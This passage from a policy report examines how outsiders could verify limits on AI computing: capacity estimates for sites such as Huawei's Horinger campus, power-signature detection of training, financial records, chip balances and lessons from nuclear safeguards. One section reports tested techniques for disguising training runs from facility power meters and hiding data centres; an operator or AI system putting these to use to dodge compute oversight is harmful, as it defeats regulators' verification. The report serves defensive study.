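Collecting more records would also expose people and companies who have done nothing wrong. Payment data can reveal a firm's suppliers, prices and plans, and a network that includes job advertisements and company owners would hold information about individuals. ChinaTalk, which wants cloud companies to report their Chinese customers, accepts that lawyers would have to find ways to limit the invasion of privacy. Banks also have to keep their suspicious activity reports confidential, so a treaty body might receive a government's conclusion that a payment looked suspicious without the records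 needed to check that conclusion.

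## Can outside evidence show what the chips were used for?

Even a perfect count of the chips at a site would not show what they had computed. A site running at full capacity could be training one very large model, training dozens of small ones or answering users' questions.

### The most a site could have computed

The number of chips limits how much computation a campus can do, because the total is the chips' combined peak rate multiplied by utilisation and time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus can do 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, it would do 4.8 × 10¹⁹ a second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2024, would take 2.4 days. In 90 days the campus could do about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three-quarters of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

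This calculation assumes that every chip works on the same run the whole time. Horinger has one operating building in its West Zone and two in its South Zone, so a developer would need fast links between the zones to use all three for one run. If the run could use only the South Zone, the 90-day total would fall to about 2.9 × 10²⁶. The calculation also assumes training with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 does half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones, and if the same is true of Huawei's chips, 16-bit training would halve the total.

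The 30% is also only an assumption. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on Nvidia's H800, which would give Horinger between 1.9 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A strict upper limit has to assume 100%, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

An analyst can also estimate how much computation a site could have done over its whole history. Horinger had about 19,000 H100e from June 2025, 41,000 from May 2026 and 81,000 from August. At 30% utilisation, those chips could have done about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by early November 2026, enough for one training run the size of Grok 4's. Two such runs would have required average utilisation above about 35%.

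### Limits on capacity and limits on training runs

If a rule capped each site at 100,000 H100e, a checker could compare the estimate for Horinger directly with the limit. A limit on single training runs is much harder to check because compliance depends on how the operator divided the chips' time. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, Horinger could complete one training run of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP or 37 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, or it could do no training.

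Evidence of capacity can show whether a site broke the limit only when the site is too small to have done so. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, that means no more than about 2,200 H100e, again assuming 90 days and 30% utilisation. With chips like Horinger's, such a site would need less than 5 megawatts, far below the sizes at which outsiders can reliably find and measure data centres.

A higher limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would help, because a site would need about 108,000 H100e to exceed it in 90 days, and Horinger has fewer. But Horinger could still exceed it in about 121 days. A run of that length is plausible, since Epoch AI assumes OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for between 90 and 165 days. Several sites could also share one run, so a checker would have to add up their capacities.

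Outside evidence is therefore much more useful for checking a limit on a country's or company's total computing capacity than for checking a limit on single training runs. The second check requires telling training apart from inference (running finished models for users).

| Evidence | How training might differ from inference | Who can get it without the operator's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, hour by hour | Steadier, and closer to the maximum | The utility, and perhaps its government |
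| Power use, several times a second | A regular rise and fall | Almost nobody, because it takes a meter at the site |
| Network layout | Fast links between thousands of chips | Equipment suppliers, but only for what they sold |
| Cloud contracts | Often no difference | The cloud company, and anyone if a party publishes the terms |
| Spending on computing | Counts as research and development (R&D) | Investors, and anyone if the company publishes accounts |

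### What electricity use can show

Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that training looks like a large, steady industrial load in hourly readings, while the load from inference rises and falls with demand. A utility could notice the difference, but a flat load is weak evidence of training because an operator could also fill an inference site's hours of low demand with work that no user is waiting for.

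Power readings taken several times a second could give more specific evidence of what the chips were used for. In most large training runs, the chips compute an update to the model together, then exchange results before starting the next one. Their power use rises while they compute and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that, because of these synchronised peaks, operators could allocate only about 3% of a training cluster's power supply to extra servers, compared with about 21% for inference.

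Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole facility could pick up this rhythm. Their software works in three steps:

1. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It looks for a strong frequency that persists from one piece to the next, allowing it to drift slowly.

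The third step matters because one slow or overheated chip can change the pace of a whole run. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% once the pace drifted slightly. The drift-tracking method detected at least 96%, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An hourly reading would average thousands of cycles into one number, so the signal would not appear in a utility's hourly records.

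The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise a run. The most effective was to vary how much work the chips did between updates. In its strongest form this hid 73% of five-minute periods, although the software still detected 87% of the runs within a day. It also made training less efficient, requiring 93% more computing to get the same result in a test with a very small language model. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

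The power readings in these tests were all simulated, and the researchers had to design the inference part themselves. The method detects a repeating pattern in power use, so large batches of inference with a similar cycle could trigger a false detection. A battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, and an operator might install one anyway to protect the grid. Even a correct detection would not show how large the training run was, so the meter would be more useful for enforcing a ban on training at a site than a limit on the size of a run. The operator would also have to let someone install the meter.

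Wasil and colleagues thought that a checker could estimate a site's FLOP reasonably well from its total electricity use, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Later measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips cast doubt on this. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that the operator controls how much energy each operation takes, for example by choosing the number format.

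In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. The 116% is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41%. With the strictest extra conditions, the bound fell to 5.9%. One way to tighten the bound is to let the checker rerun the declared work, which takes much more cooperation than installing a meter.

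### Networks and cloud contracts

A large training run needs fast links between thousands of chips, while answering a user's question takes only a small group of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest a rule based on this difference. For example, inspectors could allow fast links within groups of 128 chips but keep the links between groups too slow for training. Text written for users could still leave each group because it takes up little data. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the operator's code.

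Without access, an outsider can learn about the network only from orders for switches and cables. Even a complete list of those orders would show only that the operator could have trained a model there, since chips with fast links can also run models for users. Finding out what the chips were doing would require the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose, which would record random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip. Taps further from the chips, such as those between servers, would reveal less.

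The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 describes its contracts for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts their total at $782 billion to $807 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower total. The prospectus left the total blank, so the two articles probably counted different commitments.

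The contracts contain little information about how the chips are used, so an outsider who knew exactly which chips Anthropic rented would still not know which of them had trained Claude. Anthropic calls its computing "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it allocates that computing among training, research and customers.

### Spending on research and on users

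Financial documents give the best public figures for how developers divide their computing, although they cover whole companies rather than sites. Documents that OpenAI shared with investors, and that journalists saw, showed 2024 costs of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it, which gives about $5 billion for training and research combined. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion.

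Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million. Most of the other R&D spending probably went to experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

To estimate the cost of training GPT-4.5, Epoch AI first estimated the number of chips used, which it put at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. This was based partly on its analysis of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which drew on satellite images. It combined the chip count with the length of the run and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives $1.2 billion. The images could help estimate the number of chips, but not how long OpenAI used them or for which model.

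Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both published accounts to sell shares in Hong Kong. The table adds more recent figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and period | R&D computing | Share of computing for users | Final runs as a share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | About a quarter | 9.6% |
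| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | About half | No estimate |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | No estimate | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | No estimate | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | At most 34% | No estimate |

Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips idle more often, so a dollar spent on a final run tends to pay for more operations. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million.

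No standard ratio would let an outsider work out how a developer uses its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI moved towards inference between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic moved the other way. By Tom's Hardware's figures, serving paying and free users accounted for at most 49% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 34% a year later, even though its revenue had grown 14-fold.

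Total R&D spending is also a poor guide to the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D spending on computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025. Yet the final run for GPT-5, released that year, used less computing than GPT-4.5's.

The same accounts are more useful for checking a developer's total capacity. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, that would pay to rent about 690,000 to 1.4 million H100e around the clock. In September, before the prospectus came out, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.7 million. The comparison is rough because the spending covers more than chips, and newer chips may cost less per H100e.

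### Owners, landlords and tenants

To find out what a site's chips are doing, an outsider first has to know which company to ask. One firm may own the chips, another the building, and a third may run its models there. Anthropic has agreed to rent about $41 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from the cloud company Lambda, and either side can cancel most of the deal if Lambda doesn't lease the building in time. A satellite image of that building would not show that Anthropic was using the chips, and the landlord's accounts might not either.

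Even a developer that owns its data centres may not be their only user. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An analyst who assumed that SpaceXAI used all its own chips would overstate its computing and understate theirs. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders sometimes can't tell how a site's capacity is divided among its users. It names Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger but doesn't name a user.

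A large AI site does not necessarily belong to a frontier developer. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the world total at around 20 million, so other users had more than two-thirds of it. The five may have a larger share of the capacity at the largest sites, but these figures don't show whether they do.

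Information about who runs data centres is incomplete too. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some of them only planned, for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, and weighted projects by the money invested because few owners disclosed the number of chips.

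| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another country | 12% | Almost none |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operate between 48% and 84% of the total by investment, depending on who runs the unidentified projects. The study probably understates China's share because little information about Chinese projects is public. Its data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

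Richardson and colleagues found that 537 of the 775 projects involved a foreign government or company as an operator, funder, owner or hardware supplier. The host country may therefore control the land while a company in another country holds the records of who rents the chips.

An operator is not necessarily the user, so even a complete version of this table would not show who trained what, only which companies to ask. If the operator is American, the US government may be able to demand its tenants' names, although the company might resist or local law might prevent disclosure. For the 36% of investment with no identified operator, a government would first have to find out which company to ask.

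## How much do the sources add to one another?

A satellite image might show an unexplained building with large chillers, while electricity and import records point to the same address. The combined evidence is stronger if each clue is rare at buildings without AI computing, and if the clues are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason.

### Why most alarms can be false

Imagine a country with 10,000 large buildings, 5 of which are undeclared data centres. Software that searches satellite images flags 90% of the undeclared data centres and 1% of the other buildings:

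true hits = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

false hits = 0.01 × 9,995 = about 100

A flagged building therefore has only about a 4% chance of being an undeclared data centre, even though the software wrongly flags just 1% of other buildings. There are so many other buildings that the false flags far outnumber the correct ones.

A likelihood ratio measures how much a clue should change an analyst's mind:

likelihood ratio = chance of the clue at an undeclared data centre / chance of the clue at another building

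For the software's flag, the ratio is 90% / 1%, or 90. The odds after the clue are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The odds for a building picked at random are about 1 to 2,000, and the flag raises them to about 1 to 22, which is the same probability of 4%.

Suppose that 60% of undeclared data centres use an unusual amount of electricity for their size, compared with 3% of other buildings, a ratio of 20. Suppose also that import records link the owners of 50% of undeclared data centres to shipments of servers, compared with the owners of 5% of other buildings, a ratio of 10. If the clues are independent, finding the first multiplies the odds that a building is an undeclared data centre by 20, and finding the second multiplies them by another 10.

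| Clues found | Undeclared data centres left | Other buildings left | Chance for each building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Image and electricity | 2.7 | 3 | 47% |
| Image, electricity and imports | 1.35 | 0.15 | 90% |

In the table, only 1.35 of the 5 undeclared data centres would have all three clues on average, so a regulator that investigated only buildings with all three would miss most of them. It would do better to use the clues to decide which buildings to investigate first. A flagged building with ordinary electricity use would still have an almost 2% chance of being an undeclared data centre, far higher than the chance for a building picked at random.

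All of these percentages depend on the assumed number of undeclared sites. With 50 sites instead of 5, each flagged building would have a 31% chance of being one. Nobody knows the number for a real country, and nobody has measured the error rates, so an analyst's claim to be 90% sure of a site depends partly on assumptions.

### When two clues have the same cause

High electricity use is probably more common among the false hits than among other innocent buildings, but the 47% in the table assumes it is equally rare in both. Software that looks for cooling equipment would tend to flag factories and cryptocurrency mines by mistake, and they use a lot of electricity too. If 30% of the false hits had high electricity use, the clue's ratio would fall from 20 to 2. The chance for each building would then rise only to 8%, and the import records would bring it to 47% instead of 90%. A news report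 that only repeats the satellite analysis has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the chance at all.

Combined methods also miss more sites when they fail for the same reason. Two methods that each find 90% of sites would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated, but 10% if the same trick defeated both. Wasil and colleagues compare a good combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. One trick they list, putting a data centre inside a power plant, could defeat several methods at once. The data centre would be hard to spot in electricity records, and the plant's heat might hide it from an infrared camera.

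Estimates of a site's size have a similar problem. Averaging several estimates reduces the error, but if they tend to be wrong in the same direction, they are worth fewer independent ones:

equivalent independent estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, some of which may be based on the developer's own figures. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the six would be worth only 1.7 independent estimates. If each had a typical error of 20%, their average would have a typical error of 15%, compared with 8% if the errors were unrelated. Adding more estimates of the same kind could not bring the average's typical error below 14%.

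### Tracing a number to its origin

Analysts rarely know how correlated two estimates are, but they can ask whether one would change if the other turned out to be wrong. The site costs that Epoch AI publishes would change with its power estimates, so they are not independent evidence of power. Epoch AI calculates them from power at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 237 megawatts of IT power at Google's Omaha site would cost $9.0 billion. If Epoch AI had put the power at 300 megawatts, the cost would have been $11.4 billion and would have seemed to fit the power estimate just as well.

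Epoch AI infers some chip types from each owner's purchases, which it also has to estimate. About half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue in 2023 to 2025 came from five large cloud companies, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital expenditure. An analyst who checked a Microsoft site's estimated computing capacity against Microsoft's capital expenditure would therefore partly be comparing the expenditure with itself.

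Epoch AI also uses what it knows about large Trainium data centres to help estimate how many chips Amazon has. Those sites therefore affect the world total that Epoch AI uses to judge how much of the world's capacity it has found.

| Evidence | Where the number comes from | What could make other evidence wrong too |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in an image | An analyst's count and a formula | The formula, at every site with that cooling |
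| Air permit | The developer's application | A change in the developer's plans |
| Utility statement | Meter readings or a supply contract | For a contract, the developer's forecast of its needs |
| Direct chip count | The owner or a supplier | For an owner's count, its reasons to misstate it |
| Epoch AI's site cost | IT power multiplied by a fixed rate | Any error in the power |

A permit, a supply contract and a press release can all contain the same number because the developer supplied it to all three. Their agreement shows that the developer was consistent, but the site may still end up half the planned size. A meter reading is much better evidence because it depends on the power the equipment draws rather than on anyone's plans.

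A direct chip count is the best check on an estimate from cooling equipment, since the two methods share almost no steps. The count is most convincing when it comes from the supplier's delivery records, because an owner who wanted to hide chips and knew that analysts would count the fans could declare a number that matched the fan count.

### A balance for the world's chips

Analysts can also start from all the chips that manufacturers have made and subtract the ones they can account for. For one country, the sum is:

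unlocated chips = made + imported − exported − retired or lost − located

Imports and exports cancel out worldwide. Epoch AI's December 2026 estimate is that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, which leaves 54% unlocated (90% interval, 21% to 70%).

If the world total were 20 million H100e, the unlocated 54% would be 10.8 million, with an interval of 4.2 million to 14 million. Even 4.2 million would fill 42 clusters of 100,000 H100e. The true total is probably well above 20 million by now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million, and ChinaTalk later cited 20 million. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the total were 40 million, the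 unlocated amounts would double.

Most unlocated chips are probably not hidden. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems and estimates that it covers 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's database now covers a higher share, which suggests that researchers can find many more chips by looking harder, although the two datasets cover different kinds of site. Epoch AI has also left out most data centres that opened before 2024. Some chips may not be in a data centre yet, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them once they are delivered and ready to install.

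The same source does not subtract retired chips, which inflates the unlocated amount. Epoch AI expects retirements to matter little, because sales have grown so fast that most chips are recent. The source also leaves out smaller manufacturers and Nvidia's sales before 2022, which lowers the unlocated amount.

Tracing chips to their owners leaves a much smaller remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that might still have no known owner as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This is too optimistic, because a company can put chips it is known to own in an undeclared building. The bound also depends on the total being right. A million is about 5% of the 20.2 million chips they started with, so if manufacturers had made 5% more, the remainder would double.

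An error of 5% would be small for estimates of this kind, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales mostly span a factor of about two. Epoch AI compared its model with figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips, but not in computing capacity, because Blackwell chips are much faster. The 460,000 Blackwell chips missing from the model would have a capacity of well over 460,000 H100e.

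A balance for one country can be just as uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the computing available to China, including what its companies rent abroad, is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. A secret project with a million H100e would be much smaller than the 3 million difference between those two figures.

A sudden change in the amount left over may be more revealing than the amount itself. Epoch AI's similar balance for high-bandwidth memory assigns the supply to known AI chips and puts the rest under "Other". In the last quarter of 2024, "Other" rose to about 38% of supply, while Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory ahead of American export controls. A jump in unlocated chips could be a similar warning sign, but only if it were large enough to stand out from the usual errors. The memory balance also takes its chip numbers from Epoch AI's sales estimates, so it would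 not reveal an error in them.

### How nuclear accountants judge a gap

Nuclear accountants have a name for what is left over at the end of their sums, material unaccounted for, or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* defines it as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of a period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 880. Its books then show 120 kilograms. If its staff measure 117, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

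Those 3 kilograms could be stolen plutonium or a measurement error, so accountants combine the uncertainties in all four quantities into a standard error for the MUF. If that standard error is 1 kilogram and errors follow a normal distribution, a MUF of 3 kilograms is about 55 times as likely after a theft of 2 kilograms as after no theft. If the standard error is 5 kilograms, it is only about 1.2 times as likely, so the same MUF is almost no evidence of theft. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes the aim as detecting a shift in a series of MUF values, which is hard when the shift is small compared with the error.

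Inspectors know these errors because they have measured them. The IAEA has a database of more than 30 years of its own measurements, each paired with the value that a state declared, according to ESARDA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials 2022*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that laboratory analysis typically has an uncertainty of 0.1% to 1%.

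The IAEA tests whether the sender's and receiver's figures for a shipment differ by more than measurement error can explain (*IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation*, 2014). Analysts who compare two countries' trade records for servers make a similar comparison, but they don't know how large a difference to expect when nothing is wrong.

The global chip balance has no comparable record of past errors. Epoch AI's intervals reflect its judgement about uncertain prices, sales and sites, and it has had few chances to compare the results with true counts. The balance would also need to be very accurate. If a checker accepts false alarms 5% of the time and wants to catch a violation 95% of the time, the missing amount has to be at least 3.3 standard errors. To detect 100,000 missing H100e, the standard error could be no more than about 30,000, or 0.15% of a world total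 of 20 million. If the standard error were 10% of the total, the balance could reliably detect only projects of 6.6 million H100e or more, even if researchers had located every other chip.

### What a balance for chips would need

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium because people can count them. The Department of Energy treats some material unaccounted for (MUF) as normal at sites that handle material in bulk. At sites that handle only separate items, the MUF should be zero, and a nonzero figure indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake. A declared data centre could meet this stricter standard if its owner kept a register of every chip by serial number.

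A worldwide count of chips would balance in the same way only if manufacturers reported every chip they made and both the seller and the buyer reported every transfer. Governments would probably have to keep the national records. Nuclear safeguards agreements require each state to maintain its own accounting system, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008).

Owners would also need to prove that they had scrapped chips. If they scrapped 3% of 20 million H100e in a year, false claims of scrapping could hide up to 600,000 H100e. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore proposes inspections where owners destroy chips, along with cameras and GPS devices for chips in transit. It tentatively concludes that its full system would be highly reliable, partly because anyone who seriously tried to use many chips at undeclared locations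 would face at least five layers of defence.

But those layers could fail together. If a state left 200,000 chips out of its opening inventory, the accounting reports would balance without them, and cameras at declared sites would never record them. Only methods that do not start from the inventory, such as surprise inspections, satellites and human sources, could reveal them. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, distinguishes in the same way between checking that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material and finding undeclared facilities. For chips, the opening inventory is the hardest part, because manufacturers sold millions before anyone kept such a register.

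Even a perfect register would account only for the chips, not for the work they do. Comparing a data centre's declared jobs with the computation its chips performed is a separate balance, and some discrepancy is normal, as it is in accounting for bulk material. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so an operator might honestly declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. A checker would need to know how large such differences usually are before treating one as a sign of a hidden run.

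## What can a regulator or treaty body conclude from this evidence?

A building with large chillers that appears on no list gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but rarely enough evidence to punish anyone. There are several steps between asking questions and punishing someone, and the later ones require stronger evidence because mistakes there do more harm.

### From an anomaly to a finding

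Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe steps a checker could take when evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. The checker could first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the answer did not settle the matter, it could investigate the suspicious site or company more closely, with more satellite images, interviews and random checks. It could then ask for more information than the agreement normally allows, even the developer's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.

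How sure the checker should be before each step depends on the cost of the two possible mistakes:

act if chance of a violation > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

If ignoring a real violation would be 99 times as bad as sending a needless letter, the regulator or treaty body should write whenever the chance of a violation is above 1%. If ignoring a violation would be four times as bad as a needless inspection, the threshold for inspecting is 20%. If a wrongful penalty would be 19 times as bad as letting a violator go, the threshold for a penalty is 95%. These ratios are only examples, and governments would have to choose their own.

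| Step | What the checker does | Example threshold | Is outside evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Notes something that does not fit | None | Yes |
| Query | Asks the owner or its government about it | 1% | Yes |
| Explanation | Tests the answer | None | Often, if the answer concerns something visible or recorded |
| Inspection | Sends people to the site | 20% | Often enough to justify the visit |
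| Judgement | Decides whether someone broke the rule | 95% | Rarely, unless the rule itself concerns something visible |

In the earlier example of a country with five undeclared data centres, a building flagged only by image software had a 4% chance of being one of them, which would justify a letter. Unusual electricity use raised the chance to 47%, enough for an inspection. Import records raised it to 90%, which is still too low for a penalty.

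A regulator or treaty body can learn more from an owner's explanation of an anomaly than from the anomaly itself, because it can test the explanation. If the owner says that a building with many chillers is a cold store, there should be lorries and loading bays. If the owner says that missing chips are in a warehouse, it has to name the warehouse. A false explanation is often better evidence of a violation than the original anomaly.

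The steps also take time. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model is too late. Huawei's Horinger campus could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a few days, so a 30-day deadline for answering letters would be useless against a run of that size. That deadline could work for a limit on capacity, since a large site takes months to build.

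### The number of inspections

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a government's political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspections.

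Good leads can matter more than the number of visits. An inspector who visits three unrelated sites, each with a 47% chance of being an undeclared data centre, will find at least one about 85% of the time. Visiting seven unrelated sites with a 4% chance each would find one only about 25% of the time. Better outside evidence might persuade a government to accept fewer inspections.

This evidence might also fail to persuade anyone. Opponents of a nuclear test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side emphasised the assumptions that suited its case. Underground and underwater data centres could cause a similar dispute over an AI treaty.

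Daley recommends that the two sides test their methods together before their positions become fixed. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests over two decades, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used concepts the group had developed. A blind search for data centres would be a quick way to start and would give negotiators measured error rates to discuss.

### Rules about things that satellites can see

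The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited both interference with monitoring satellites and deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but it did not require either side to change its normal construction practices. A similar clause for AI would forbid an owner to hide chillers under netting but would allow a roof over a data hall. Indoor chillers would be harder to classify, because they are normal in some places but cannot be counted from above.

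The 1991 START treaty let each side ask the other to display mobile missile launchers in the open, where satellites could count them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments like START's could make satellite monitoring of AI more effective by preventing interference and helping states exchange data.

Satellite images also came close to proving a violation of the 1972 treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983, American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted, but it looked like an early-warning radar. The United States declared it a violation, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted it was one.

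The images were useful because the treaty restricted the radar's position and direction, both of which were visible. Even so, the Soviet Union disputed the radar's purpose for six years. An AI agreement would leave less to dispute if it required owners to declare every building above a set cooling capacity than if it covered only buildings used for training.

### Images and purchases in Syria and Iraq

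In September 2007, Israel bombed a building near Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert, and Syria then cleared the site. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military facility. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. The agency also examined satellite images from before the bombing, the capacity of the cooling-water pumps, and Syria's purchases abroad. In May 2011 it concluded the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

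Images, cooling capacity and purchases are the main outside evidence about data centres. The same kinds of evidence helped the IAEA's board find Syria in breach of its obligations, but the finding took nearly four years and also relied on samples from the site. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of the board's 35 members voted for the finding.

The International Atomic Energy Agency collects such evidence routinely. Many states report their exports of specified nuclear equipment to it, and some companies voluntarily tell it about suspicious enquiries from buyers. Server makers could do the same for orders of AI hardware.

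American intelligence agencies misread purchases and images before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the US Department of Energy's specialists, who knew most about centrifuges, thought they were more suitable for artillery rockets. Less than two weeks before the invasion, IAEA inspectors in Iraq also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and American investigators later agreed. That the specialists were right is a good reason to show a suspicious order for switches or chillers to engineers who have installed them.

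Analysts saw tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots and took them for vehicles that supported chemical weapons. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that such trucks also had ordinary uses. It also found that an apparent rise in activity at the depots may have reflected the United States taking more pictures. Anyone who tracks data centres could likewise mistake more observation for more construction. Epoch AI's database grew from 13 sites to 99 in about a year, partly because its researchers had looked at more places.

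Iraq's case also shows that a refusal to cooperate doesn't prove guilt. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors for years, although Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpiles in the early 1990s. American investigators later concluded that he wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. A company might turn inspectors away to protect its designs or a military customer. An agreement can make refusal a breach, but the finding should then cover only the refusal, not what was in the building.

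### Which current rules create a duty to test?

Outside evidence can show a breach only if a duty exists. The table covers the main instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it requires | What outside evidence could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Notification of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Whether a developer far above the threshold has notified |
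| US export controls | Binding | Licences for some chip exports and some remote access to chips | Where chips went and, sometimes, who rents them |
| Illinois's audit law | Binding | Audits from 2028 | Nothing about the audits yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board reviews | Whether companies make the promised announcements |
| US–China dialogue | Political | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Almost nothing |

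Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission can demand documents, and it can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer has not reported it. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classifies this way, so outsiders can look for omissions.

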